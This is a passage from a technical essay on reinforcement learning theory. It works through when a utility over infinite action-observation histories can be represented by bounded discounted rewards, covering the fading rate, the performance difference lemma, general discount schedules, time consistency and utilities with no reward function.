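Suppose that an agent chooses between a and b, and that its utility is γ^(n−1) if its first b comes at step n and 0 if it never chooses b. After n a's, the possible utilities run from 0 to γ^n, so the stakes are 1 and stay at 1 until the agent chooses b. The midpoint is γ^n/2. Choosing b moves it to γ^n, which gives a reward of 1/2 whatever γ is. But a designer can also pay in instalments, with a reward of −(1−γ)/2 at every step before the first b and +(1−γ)/2 at that step and every later one. If the first b comes at step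 n+1, the return is

−(1−γ^n)/2 + γ^n/2 = γ^n − 1/2,

which is the utility minus a constant. At γ = 0.99 no reward is larger than 0.005.

The same idea works for every utility that satisfies the condition. Around each estimate V(h_n), draw an error bar that extends Cγ^n/2 to either side. At each step, move the estimate only as far as necessary for the new, shorter bar to cover every utility that is still possible. The old bar covered everything possible before the step, so it also covers everything possible afterwards. The new bar is at least as long as the remaining spread, so there is room to place it inside the old one and still cover the remaining range. The estimate then moves by at most the difference between the two half-lengths,

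Cγ^(t−1)/2 − Cγ^t/2 = γ^(t−1) (1−γ)C/2,

and the reward is at most (1−γ)C/2 in size. Since no reward function can do better, the smallest possible limit on the size of the rewards is exactly (1−γ)/2 times the largest stakes. The price is delay, because part of the reward for an action may arrive long after the agent took it.

### A distance between histories

The condition can also be stated in terms of distance. Let two different histories that agree for exactly n steps be γ^n apart, so histories that differ at the first step are 1 apart. A function is Lipschitz with constant C if its values at any two points differ by at most C times the distance between them. The condition D(h_n) ≤ Cγ^n holds for every prefix h_n exactly when U is Lipschitz with constant C.

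To see this, take two histories that agree for exactly n steps, so that they share the prefix h_n and are γ^n apart. If the condition holds, their utilities differ by at most Cγ^n, which is C times their distance. Conversely, any two continuations of h_n are at most γ^n apart, so a Lipschitz utility varies by at most Cγ^n among them.

Reinforcement learning theory often uses distances of this kind, but with a fixed base in place of γ. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use 2^(−n), where n is the length of the common prefix. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) measures the distance between two policies as e^(−k), where k is the first step at which they can differ, and uses it to prove that discounted value depends continuously on the policy. The choice of base doesn't affect continuity, since every base gives the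 same convergent sequences, but it does affect the Lipschitz condition. A utility that is Lipschitz for base 1/2 has bounded rewards at γ = 1/2. The β example with β = 0.9 is not Lipschitz for base 1/2, because histories that agree for n steps are 2^(−n) apart while their utilities can differ by 9 × 0.9^n.

Under the γ-based condition, if two policies behave alike for the first n steps, their expected utilities in any given environment also differ by at most Cγ^n, whatever they do afterwards. This is because both policies give each prefix h_n the same probability.

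Yang and colleagues work with uniform continuity, which is weaker than the Lipschitz condition. A utility is uniformly continuous if for every tolerance ε there is a horizon H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have utilities within ε of each other. With finite alphabets, as they note, the Heine–Cantor theorem gives every continuous utility this property. So if the spread shrinks to zero along each single history, then D_n, the largest spread left by any prefix of n steps, also shrinks to zero. Their definition leaves open how fast H grows as the tolerance gets smaller, and that is exactly what bounded rewards restrict. If D_n ≤ Cγ^n, a horizon of

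H = log(C/ε) / log(1/γ),

rounded up, is enough. In the β example with β = 0.9, C is 9 at γ = 0.9. For a tolerance of 0.01 the horizon is 65 steps, and each further halving of the tolerance adds about 6.6 steps.

### The fading rate

Instead of testing one discount factor at a time, we can compute a single number from the utility. The fading rate is

γ* = lim sup (D_n)^(1/n) as n grows.

The limit superior is the largest value that the n-th roots keep coming arbitrarily close to as n grows. The spread of a bounded utility never increases as n grows, so γ* is at most 1.

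A discount factor γ works if it is above γ* and fails if it is below. If γ > γ*, then from some step onwards (D_n)^(1/n) is below γ, so D_n is below γ^n. A large enough C covers the finitely many earlier steps. If γ < γ*, pick a number g between them. At infinitely many steps D_n is larger than g^n, so the stakes D_n/γ^n are larger than (g/γ)^n, which grows without bound. If γ* is 1, no constant discount factor works.

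A plain limit would not work, because the spread can fall in bursts. Suppose the agent's choices matter only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and choosing a at such a step i adds 0.9^i to utility. Just before step 64, the spread is a little more than 0.9^64, but just after it, nothing matters until step 128, so the spread is only a little more than 0.9^128. The n-th root of the spread therefore swings between about 0.9 before each of these steps and about 0.81 after it. At γ = 0.85, the condition holds just after each of these steps but fails before the next one, and the reward for choosing a at step i grows like (0.9/0.85)^i. The fading rate is 0.9, the higher of the two values.

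At γ* itself, either outcome is possible. In the β example, the spread after n steps is β^(n+1)/(1−β). Its n-th root approaches β, and at γ = β the stakes are always β/(1−β), so bounded rewards exist. Now let an a at step i add iβ^i instead of β^i. This utility is still bounded, with a maximum of β/(1−β)², which is 90 when β = 0.9. Its spread after n steps is

D_n = β^n [nβ/(1−β) + β/(1−β)²].

The factor in brackets grows only in proportion to n, so its n-th root approaches 1 and the fading rate is again β. But at γ = β the stakes equal the bracket itself, which grows without limit, and bounded rewards are impossible. The stakes for both utilities at β = 0.9 are:

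| Utility added by an a at step i | γ | Stakes at the start | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^i | 0.85 | 9 | 16 | about 2,700 |
| 0.9^i | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9^i | 0.95 | 9 | 5.2 | 0.04 |
| i × 0.9^i | 0.85 | 90 | 319 | about 300,000 |
| i × 0.9^i | 0.9 | 90 | 180 | 990 |
| i × 0.9^i | 0.95 | 90 | 105 | 4.4 |

For the second utility, the rewards stay bounded for every γ above 0.9 but not at 0.9 itself, so there is no smallest γ that works. The closer γ is to 0.9, the higher the rewards rise before they fall. If the baseline policy always chooses b, the reward for choosing a at step t is 0.9t when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.91, it peaks at about 30 near step 90 and then falls toward zero, and when γ = 0.95, it peaks at about 6.5 near step 18.

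Discounts that vary with what happens fit the same scheme. Kozachinskiy (2020), in *Continuous Positional Payoffs*, studies games whose payoff is a continuous function of an infinite string of labels. The best-known payoffs of this kind are the multi-discounted ones. Each label x has its own reward w(x) and its own discount factor λ(x), and the string x₁x₂x₃… has the payoff

w(x₁) + λ(x₁)w(x₂) + λ(x₁)λ(x₂)w(x₃) + …

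If the labels are pairs of an action and an observation, this is a utility over histories. The first n labels multiply everything that comes later by λ(x₁)λ(x₂)…λ(x_n), so the spread after n steps is this product times the initial spread. The product is largest when every label is the one with the highest discount factor, λ_max. Unless the payoff is constant, the fading rate is therefore λ_max, and the condition holds at γ = λ_max. The matching reward at step t is

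w(x_t) × λ(x₁)…λ(x_(t−1)) / λ_max^(t−1),

which is never larger in size than w(x_t). A single discount factor can thus replace many, provided that the reward may depend on the prefix. Rewards that depend on the past through a reward machine, a finite automaton that emits a fixed number at each of its transitions, satisfy the condition even more directly. Yang and colleagues treat such machines as one of their main examples. With only finitely many transitions the rewards are bounded, so the spread shrinks at least as fast as the machine's own discount.

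Exponentially growing rewards therefore often mean that the designer set γ too low. Bounded rewards may still represent the utility, and if γ* is below 1, raising γ above γ* prevents the exponential growth.

If γ > γ*, the stakes shrink towards zero instead. In the β example with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, they fall from 9 at the start to less than 0.001 after 100 steps. With midpoint estimates, the rewards shrink too. Other estimates can keep rewards large, but only if later rewards nearly cancel them, since every reward function for the same utility has the same stakes. The agent's preferences stay the same in all these cases. In effect, part of the discounting is built into the rewards, so γ alone no longer indicates how far ahead the agent's choices matter.

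### Ranking policies in one known environment

So far, the reward function has had to match the utility on every history, and therefore in every environment. A designer who knows the environment may only need rewards that rank policies correctly in it. This can be much easier, because some of the variation in utility comes from chance events that affect all policies equally.

Let the controllable spread S(h_n) be the highest minus the lowest expected utility V_π(h_n) over all policies π. An average lies within the range of the values averaged, so S(h_n) ≤ D(h_n). If some policies in this environment differ in expected utility, then bounded rewards with discount factor γ can reproduce the ranking of all policies, including randomising ones, if and only if there is a constant C such that S(h_n) ≤ Cγ^n for every prefix h_n that can occur.

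Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin after each action. Taking action a at step i adds 0.9^i to utility, and heads at step i adds 0.99^i. The full spread is 9 × 0.9^n + 99 × 0.99^n, so the fading rate is 0.99 and no bounded rewards work in every environment at γ = 0.95. But the agent cannot influence the coin, so the controllable spread is only 9 × 0.9^n.

Rewards that follow every change in expected utility do badly here. At step 101 with γ = 0.95, heads produces a reward of about 31 and tails about −31, while choosing a over b is worth about 0.004. The large rewards average out to zero and don't affect which policy is best, but they add noise that grows with time.

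To remove it, fix a baseline policy π′ and let Q(h_(t−1), a) be the expected utility if the agent takes action a after h_(t−1) and follows the baseline from then on. Reward the agent for its choice of action and ignore the observation that follows:

r(h_t) = γ^(−(t−1)) [Q(h_(t−1), a_t) − V_π′(h_(t−1))].

The bracket is the expected utility of taking the chosen action and then following the baseline, minus the expected utility of following the baseline without taking that action first. In the coin example, with "always b" as the baseline, the reward is 0.9 × (0.9/0.95)^(t−1) for an a and 0 for a b, however the coin lands.

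To check that these rewards rank policies correctly, average over the next observation. Given h_(t−1) and a_t, the expected value of V_π′(h_t) is Q(h_(t−1), a_t), since taking the action and then following the baseline is how Q is defined. If the agent follows π, each discounted reward therefore has the same expected value as the change in V_π′ at that step. Armstrong's argument then applies, with Cγ^N as the limit on the error after N steps, and the expected return of π is

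V_π(h_0) − V_π′(h_0).

This is the expected utility of π minus a constant. Both Q(h_(t−1), a_t) and V_π′(h_(t−1)) are expected utilities of policies available after h_(t−1). They therefore differ by at most S(h_(t−1)), so no reward exceeds C in absolute value.

The condition is also necessary. A randomising policy can reproduce the effect of tossing a coin at the outset to decide which of two policies to follow. The earlier argument about lotteries therefore applies with policies in place of histories, and if expected return and expected utility rank all policies alike, then expected return equals c times expected utility plus d, with c > 0. Now take two policies that behave identically except after one prefix h_n, which they reach with probability p. If the rewards are at most B in size, the expected returns of the two policies differ by at most p × 2Bγ^n/(1−γ). Their expected utilities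 differ by p times the difference in expected utility after h_n. The probability p cancels, and

S(h_n) ≤ 2Bγ^n / (c(1−γ)).

Since p cancels, a very unlikely prefix counts as much as a likely one. Suppose only the action right after the first tails matters, and choosing a there is worth 0.95^n if the first tails came at step n. With "always b" as the baseline and γ = 0.9, the reward for that a is (0.95/0.9)^n, which has no upper limit. No other reward function with this discount factor can keep rewards bounded and still rank every pair of policies correctly. But the chance that the first 20 tosses all land heads is less than one in a million. If the designer sets the reward to zero when the first tails comes after step 20, the rewards are bounded and every policy's expected utility is off by less than a millionth. The exact condition is therefore a strict standard for a designer who could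 accept a tiny error.

Like the rewards in Armstrong's theorem, these rewards guarantee the right ranking only under the probabilities that went into them.

### The performance difference lemma

The formula for V_π(h_0) − V_π′(h_0) is a version of a standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, which researchers credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For a state s and an action a, the advantage is A_π′(s, a) = Q_π′(s, a) − V_π′(s), the gain from taking a once instead of following π′ straight away. The lemma relates the values of two policies:

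V_π(s_0) − V_π′(s_0) = E_π[A_π′(s_0, a_0) + γ A_π′(s_1, a_1) + γ² A_π′(s_2, a_2) + …].

The course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* prove the lemma by recursion. The gap between the two policies' values at s_0 equals the expected advantage of the first action that π takes, plus γ times the expected gap at the next state. Repeating this step for each later gap produces the whole sum.

The lemma starts from a discounted reward function, whereas the derivation above starts from a utility. If the utility is a discounted return, the two agree exactly, because the effect of an action at step t on total utility is then γ^(t−1) times its advantage, and dividing by γ^(t−1) leaves the advantage. So a designer can replace a reward function with the advantages of any baseline policy, which changes every policy's expected return by the same constant.

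The lemma also does not require a small set of states. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) defines Q and V on whole histories. Each prefix is then a state that never recurs, and the recursion works as before.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the return of each single history, before any averaging. They treat the randomness of the environment as the moves of an imaginary second agent, nature, and give nature an advantage function too. Applied to a continuous utility over histories, their decomposition becomes

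U(h) = V_π′(h_0) + Σ [Q(h_(t−1), a_t) − V_π′(h_(t−1))] + Σ [V_π′(h_t) − Q(h_(t−1), a_t)].

The first sum is the part due to the agent's choices, which they call skill. The second is luck, the difference between how each step turned out and how it would turn out on average. Their example is two people who buy lottery tickets with different numbers, one of whom wins. Neither choice of numbers had an advantage, so the whole difference between their returns is luck. Each luck term has an expected value of zero given the prefix and the action, so taking expectations removes the luck terms and gives the lemma.

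An example from Wyeth and Hutter is small enough to check all this by hand. At each step the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to the number it chose, with weight (1/2)^t at step t. Action 2 also has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. To fit this into infinite histories, we treat an interaction that has ended as continuing forever with empty observations and zero rewards. Always choosing 1 is worth 1, and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. These are the best and worst expected values, so the controllable spread at the start is 1/3. The full spread is 2, because an agent that always chooses 2 may get nothing or may survive every step and collect 2. Five-sixths of the full spread is therefore beyond the agent's control. Both spreads halve at every step while the interaction lasts, so γ = 1/2 gives bounded rewards with either one.

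Let "always 1" be the baseline. Choosing 2 once and then returning to the baseline is worth 3/4, because with probability 1/2 the agent survives, receives a weighted reward of 1, and has another 1/2 to come. The new reward is therefore 0 for action 1 and 3/4 − 1 = −1/4 for action 2, at every step until the interaction ends. An agent that always chooses 2 is still active at step t with probability (1/2)^(t−1), and the discount contributes the same factor again, so its expected return is

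−1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = −1/3.

This matches the difference between 2/3 and 1. Under the original rewards, action 2 looks better at first because it gives twice as much reward when the agent survives. The new rewards already include the loss from ending early.

The expectation in the lemma is over the states that the new policy π visits, not those that the baseline visits. This makes no difference for a fixed reward function, because the agent collects its rewards in whatever states it visits, but it matters when a learner improves its policy using data from the old one. Kakade and Langford therefore study the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. This average predicts the improvement well for a small change of policy, but it can be badly misleading for a complete switch, because the new policy may reach states that the old one rarely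 visited.

Their remedy is to follow the new policy with a small probability α at each step, and the old policy otherwise. They measure value as a normalised average reward per step, so if rewards lie between 0 and R, values do too. If the new policy's advantage, averaged over the states the old policy visits, is 𝔸 > 0, then setting α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/(8R). For example, when R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.2, α and the guaranteed improvement are both 0.005. For fixed 𝔸, both α and the guaranteed improvement shrink as R grows.

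## Utilities that fade too slowly for any constant discount factor

In the β example, the utility of later choices shrinks exponentially, so a designer can keep the rewards bounded by setting γ to at least β. Armstrong's second example replaces β^i with 1/i². U is now the sum of 1/i² over all steps i at which the agent chooses a. Always choosing a gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, about 1.64, and always choosing b gives 0, so U is bounded. After n steps the spread is

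D(h_n) = 1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + …,

which lies between 1/(n+1) and 1/n. The n-th root of 1/n approaches 1, so the fading rate is 1 and no constant γ below 1 gives bounded rewards. Knowing the environment doesn't help here, because with only one possible observation the agent controls the whole spread.

With "always b" as the baseline, b earns nothing and an a at step t earns γ^(−(t−1))/t²:

| Step | Utility added by a | Reward at γ = 0.99 | Reward at γ = 0.999 |
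|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.000025 | 0.00018 | 0.000031 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.023 | 0.0000027 |
| 2,000 | 0.00000025 | 133 | 0.0000018 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 4 × 10^35 | 0.00022 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000000025 | 5 × 10^78 | 1.2 |

At γ = 0.99, the rewards fall until about step 200 because t² at first grows faster than the power of 1/γ. They then rise and pass their starting value of 1 at step 1,450. A designer who tested the agent for 1,000 steps would see no reward larger than the first. Raising γ to 0.999 only delays the crossing to about step 19,800.

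A designer who can accept a small error could stop giving rewards at some step. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards after step 1,449, no reward exceeds 1, and the return differs from U by less than 0.0007. But the agent is then indifferent between a and b at every later step. Two other fixes keep the representation exact.

### Other discount schedules

The first fix is to allow weights that shrink more slowly than γ^t for any constant γ < 1. A discount schedule is any sequence of positive weights w_1, w_2, w_3, … with a finite sum, and the return becomes Σ w_t r(h_t). With w_t = 1/t², a reward of 1 for every a and 0 for every b represents U exactly.

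Which utilities a schedule can handle depends on its tail sums. Let W_n = w_(n+1) + w_(n+2) + … be the total weight of all steps after step n. The general condition is:

*A bounded utility U equals a constant plus a weighted sum of rewards no larger than B in size if and only if D(h_n) ≤ 2B·W_n for every prefix h_n, including the empty one.*

The proof of one direction is the same as for constant γ, except that the rewards after step n now contribute at most B·W_n in absolute value to each return.

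The other direction uses the same error bars as before, but the bar around V(h_n) now extends B·W_n to either side. It can cover every utility still possible, because these span at most 2B·W_n. Start with V(h_0) at the midpoint of all the possible utilities, and at each step move the estimate only as far as necessary. At step t it then moves by at most the difference between the two half-lengths,

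B·W_(t−1) − B·W_t = B·w_t.

The reward is the change in the estimate divided by w_t, so its absolute value is at most B. Since W_n shrinks to zero, the estimates approach U along every history, and the return is U(h) − V(h_0).

For the weights γ^(t−1), the tail sum is γ^n/(1−γ), so the condition becomes the earlier one with C = 2B/(1−γ). For the 1/i² utility with weights 1/t², D(h_n) equals W_n, so the smallest possible B is 1/2. The rewards are then 1/2 for a and −1/2 for b.

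The weights 1/t² still shrink too fast for some utilities. If an a at step i adds 1/i^1.5 to the utility, the spread shrinks only like 2/√n, and the reward for an a at step t is t²/t^1.5 = √t. This reward is unbounded, although it grows far more slowly than an exponential and reaches only 100 at step 10,000. Every schedule of weights fails for some continuous utility. Given any weights, let an a at step i add √W_(i−1) − √W_i. These amounts telescope, so the spread after n steps is √W_n, and its ratio to W_n grows without limit.

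If the designer may choose the schedule after seeing the utility, however, continuity is enough. Let D_n again be the largest spread left by any prefix of n steps. For a continuous utility D_n shrinks to zero, and it never increases, so the weights

w_t = D_(t−1) − D_t + 2^(−t)

are positive. Their tail sums are W_n = D_n + 2^(−n), which is at least D_n, so the condition holds with B = 1/2. Every continuous utility therefore has a schedule under which all rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2, apart from the constant. Conversely, as Wyeth and Hutter note, a discounted sum of rewards is continuous whenever the weights have a finite sum. A bounded utility thus has bounded rewards under some schedule exactly when it is continuous.

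### Rewards without a discount

The second repair weights every step equally and uses the unscaled change in the running estimate as the reward, as Armstrong does when the number of steps is known. Each estimate can stay within the range of utilities still possible, so no reward exceeds the width of U's range in absolute value. For a continuous utility, the rewards sum to U(h) − V(h_0) in the limit. In the 1/i² example with "always b" as the baseline, an a at step t earns 1/t² and a b earns 0. The rewards shrink towards zero instead of growing, so at step 1,000 the agent must detect a difference of one millionth.

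Without a discount, limiting the size of each reward does not limit their sum. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite total. The limit has to apply to the total instead, as it does in Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure its success in each environment by its expected total reward. They point out that discounting keeps the total finite and also sets how much early rewards count relative to late ones, so a measure with a discount factor would depend on the choice of γ. They therefore drop the discount, keep each reward between 0 and 1, and require that the total never exceed 1. The sizes of the rewards then determine how much early success counts relative to late success.

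Every continuous utility with values between 0 and 1 has rewards that meet these limits. Let V(h_n) be the lowest utility still possible after h_n. Further steps can only rule utilities out, so V never falls and no reward is negative. If the first reward also includes V(h_0), the total is U(h), which is at most 1.

Legg and Hutter also assume that rewards take only finitely many values, which limits the utilities that rewards can represent. If the smallest positive reward is m, a history can contain at most 1/m non-zero rewards, so only finitely many totals are possible. The 1/i² utility takes infinitely many values, so these rewards cannot represent it, even after it is rescaled to a maximum of 1. Representing it exactly requires a reward signal with unlimited precision.

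Legg and Hutter argue that a universe contains no rewards until something interprets its states as good or bad for a particular agent. Strictly, they say, a separate goal system should do this, and the limit of 1 on the agent's total reward would be part of that system. This is their reply to the objection that nothing requires the universe to keep total reward below 1. The reply suits a designer who starts from a utility function, because that designer writes the reward function and can build the limit into it.

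A limit on the total reward does not guarantee continuity, though. Wyeth and Hutter restate Mennen's example, which has no optimal policy, in terms of rewards. The first b earns 1 − 1/t if it comes at step t, and nothing else earns a reward, so the total never exceeds 1.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter try to exclude such cases when the weights have no finite sum by assuming that the expected reward still to come shrinks to zero under every policy. As worded, the assumption does not exclude this example, because a deterministic policy either chooses b at some step and gets no reward afterward, or never chooses b and gets no reward at all. Their proof that an optimal policy exists needs the remaining reward to shrink at a common rate for all policies. Bounded rewards and a discount schedule guarantee this, since the rewards after step n can contribute at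 most B·W_n.

### Keeping track of time

Both repairs require the agent to know how many steps have passed. With weights γ^(t−1), an agent at step k can divide the remaining weights by γ^(k−1) and always get 1, γ, γ², …, so it doesn't need to know k. With weights 1/t², the ratio between successive weights changes over time. The second reward counts a quarter as much as the first, but the 101st counts 98% as much as the 100th. Dropping the discount makes the rewards depend on time instead, since an a at step t then earns 1/t².

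To maximize the 1/i² utility, an agent must know which step it is on, because the same trade can be bad at one step and good at a later one. Suppose the agent can give up choosing a now in order to choose a at both of the next two steps, where it would otherwise have to choose b. At step 1 this is a bad trade, because the agent gives up 1 and gains 1/4 + 1/9, about 0.36. At step 4 it is a good trade, because the agent gives up 0.0625 and gains 1/25 + 1/36, about 0.068.

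This change of choice does not mean that the agent changes its mind. At step 1 it can already work out that the trade will be worth making at step 4. *Time Consistent Discounting* makes the distinction precise. Let w(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. The agent is time consistent if, in every environment, the plans that are best by its weights at one step are still best by its weights at every later step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k with

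w(k, t) = α_k · w(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order of policies, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two future steps changes as the agent gets older. Then we can choose the sizes of two rewards, one at each step, so that the agent's preference between them flips as it ages.

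A discount schedule satisfies the criterion with α_k = 1, because the reward at step t always has the weight w_t. Restarting the schedule at every step, so that the weight depends only on the delay t − k, usually violates it. Restarting makes w(2, t+1) = w(1, t), while the criterion requires w(2, t+1) = α_2 · w(1, t+1). Successive weights must therefore have the same ratio, so a restarted schedule satisfies the criterion only if its discount factor is constant. The economist Robert Strotz proved a continuous-time version of this in 1955.

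Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An agent that restarts the weights 1/t² every day, counting today as t = 1, reverses its preference in the same way. Thirty days ahead, it values the $100 at 100/31² ≈ 0.104 and the $110 at 110/32² ≈ 0.107. When the day comes, it values them at 100 and 110/4 = 27.5. An agent that applies 1/t² to the absolute date keeps the weights 1/31² and 1/32², so it waits for the $110.

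An agent that discounts inconsistently over time can end up with no reward at all. In another example from *Time Consistent Discounting*, an agent can collect a single reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. If it always counts the next two rewards equally and ignores the rest, it plans at step 1 to collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it prefers to wait for 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever. The paper also proves a limit on the loss that depends on how much the weights change from one step to the next, so small deviations from consistency, such as rounding errors, cause little loss.

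The criterion also rules out raising the discount factor as the agent gets older if the agent applies a single factor γ_k to its entire future at step k. Such discounting is consistent only if γ_k is the same at every step. A rising discount factor works if each factor applies to only one step. For the weights 1/t², the factor between steps t and t+1 is (t/(t+1))², which rises from 0.25 at t = 1 to about 0.98 at t = 100.

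### How far ahead the weights reach

A schedule's effective horizon is the number of further steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the remaining weight (Leike, 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). If W_n is the sum of the weights after step n, the horizon at that point is the smallest k with W_(n+k) ≤ ε·W_n. For a constant γ, this condition becomes γ^k ≤ ε, so the horizon is always log(1/ε)/log(1/γ), rounded up. For the weights 1/t², W_n is about 1/n, so the horizon is about (1/ε − 1)n and grows in proportion to the agent's age.

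Leike's table also includes the weights e^(−√t)/√t, which lie between these two cases. Their tail sum is about 2e^(−√n), so the horizon satisfies √(n+k) = √n + log(1/ε), which gives

k = 2√n · log(1/ε) + (log(1/ε))².

Leike's entry leaves out the factor 2, but the growth with √n is correct. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, adds a schedule whose horizon grows like the square of the agent's age. With ε = 1/2, the horizons are:

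| Weight at step t | Remaining weight shrinks like | Horizon after 100 steps | Horizon after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 0.99^n | 69 | 69 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | e^(−√n) | about 14 | about 139 |
| 1/t² | 1/n | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 1/(t (log t)²), from t = 2 | 1/log n | about 10,000 | about 100 million |

By the tail-sum condition, the second column also shows how slowly a utility's spread can shrink while its rewards stay bounded. A schedule that allows bounded rewards for slowly fading utilities must therefore keep a large share of its weight in the distant future.

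Hutter recommends weights like 1/t² partly because they do not require the designer to choose a time scale in advance. He compares the growing horizon to that of people, who at age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) adds that any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. These arguments apply when the rewards are already given and the designer must choose a discount schedule. When the utility is given first, it determines how much each future step matters, and changing the schedule only changes how large the rewards must be. At step n, an agent with the 1/i² utility has about half its remaining spread beyond step 2n, even if the designer uses γ = 0.99 and lets the rewards grow without bound.

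*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount schedules on an agent that knew its environment and planned by sampling possible futures. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which required six consecutive steps without any other reward. With weights t^(−1.01), the agent took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated between small and large ones, and finally pursued only the large ones. It always followed the plan it had made one step earlier. The researchers attribute the change in behaviour to the growing horizon.

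The stated weights do not support that explanation. At step 1, a reward of 1,000 at step 6 is worth 1000/6^1.01, about 164, while six rewards of 4 are worth less than 10 in total. An agent that maximised the weighted sum would pursue the large reward from the start. The early short-sightedness must therefore come from the approximate planning or some other detail of the program, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a growing horizon.

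## Utilities that depend on the endless future

In the examples with β^i and 1/i², later choices matter less and less, so the spread shrinks to zero along every history. Many simple goals lack this property. After a million steps without taking some action, an agent that must never take it can still fail, and an agent that must eventually take it can still succeed. Three goals about the action b, in the environment with a single observation, show what can happen to the rewards.

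### Never choosing b

Let U be 1 for aaaa… and 0 for every history that contains a b. While the agent has chosen only a, both values remain possible, so the spread between them stays at 1 however long the prefix. Armstrong uses this utility to show how his construction can fail. If the baseline policy is "always b", the expected utility V is 0 after every prefix. V never changes, so every reward is 0 and a reward maximiser has no reason to prefer aaaa… to any other history.

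The same construction works with "always a" as the baseline. V is 1 until the first b and 0 from then on, so the reward for a first b at step t is −γ^(−(t−1)), and all other rewards are 0. The return is 0 for aaaa… and −1 for every other history, which is U − 1. This represents U in the strictest sense, but the penalties are unbounded. At γ = 0.9, the reward for a first b at step 101 is about −37,600.

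The rewards must grow this way under any design. After n a's, the possible futures still differ in utility by 1, so their returns discounted from that point must differ by γ^(−n), and some later reward must have size at least about (1−γ)γ^(−n)/2. Changing the discount schedule doesn't help, because the tail sums of any schedule shrink to zero while the spread in utility stays at 1.

The example therefore rules out one choice of baseline, and bounded rewards, but not reward functions in general. Any baseline that is certain to choose b eventually fails here, even one that chooses b with a probability of only 1% at each step. A baseline that chooses b at step t with probability 1/(t+1)² works, because it has a probability of 1/2 of never choosing b. After n a's that probability has risen to (n+1)/(n+2), which approaches 1, the utility of aaaa…. This is an instance of Lévy's zero–one law, a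 theorem of probability theory, by which V approaches U on the histories that the baseline generates, except for a set of histories with total probability zero. "Always b" gives aaaa… a probability of zero, so the law doesn't guarantee that V approaches U on that history.

A designer can also skip the baseline and use the highest utility still possible as the running estimate. This estimate is 1 until the first b and 0 afterwards, so it gives the same penalties. The midpoint between the highest and lowest possible utilities, which worked for continuous utilities, fails here because it stays at 1/2 along aaaa…, whose utility is 1.

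### Choosing b at some time

The opposite goal has utility 1 if the agent ever chooses b and 0 for aaaa…. The estimate that works here is the lowest utility still possible, which is 0 until the first b and 1 afterwards. If the first b comes at step t, it earns a reward of γ^(−(t−1)), so the return equals U exactly. "Always a" is again a suitable baseline and "always b" is not, even though it is now an optimal policy.

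Because the reward for the first b grows with t, the agent is indifferent about when it chooses b, as U requires. If the first b earned a reward of 1 whenever it came, its return would be γ^(t−1), and the agent would prefer to choose b sooner. This preference does no harm in a deterministic environment where b is always available, but it can lead to the wrong choice when the quickest way to b is also the riskiest, as the section on temporal logic below shows.

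### Choosing b infinitely often

Let U be 1 if the agent chooses b infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. U has no reward function, so Armstrong's claim that some bounded utilities have none is true.

Assume that some reward function represents U, with rewards as large as you like. Write S_n for the discounted sum of the rewards up to step n. Now build a history as follows:

1. Choose b until S_n exceeds 2/3, and at least once. This must happen eventually, because continuing with b forever would give a history with utility 1, so S_n would approach 1.
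2. Choose a until S_n falls below 1/3. This must happen too, because continuing with a forever would give a history with only finitely many b's, so S_n would approach 0.
3. Go back to the first step.

The resulting history contains infinitely many b's, so its utility is 1. But S_n rises above 2/3 and falls below 1/3 infinitely often, so it has no limit and the history has no return, which contradicts the assumption.

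The proof doesn't depend on the size of the rewards or on the discount, so it applies to every discount schedule, to undiscounted sums and to any other running estimate that depends only on the prefix. It also rules out a reward that ranks the policies correctly without matching their utilities. Histories with infinitely many b's all tie, so they would need one common return, and all other histories would need a single lower one. Any two thresholds between these two returns can replace 2/3 and 1/3. A reward can still represent the utility in the weakest sense, by sharing an optimal policy with it, and a reward of 1 for every b does this.

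### Which utilities have a reward function at all

A utility has a reward function exactly when some estimates on prefixes converge to it along every history. These utilities are the functions of Baire class 1, which are the pointwise limits of sequences of continuous functions. An estimate that depends only on the first n steps is continuous, so every utility with a reward function is of Baire class 1. Conversely, suppose continuous functions f_1, f_2, … converge pointwise to U. Since the alphabets are finite, each f_k is within 1/k of some function of a long enough prefix. We get estimates that converge to U by using the approximation to f_1 until the prefix is long enough for the approximation to f_2, then switching to that one, and so on.

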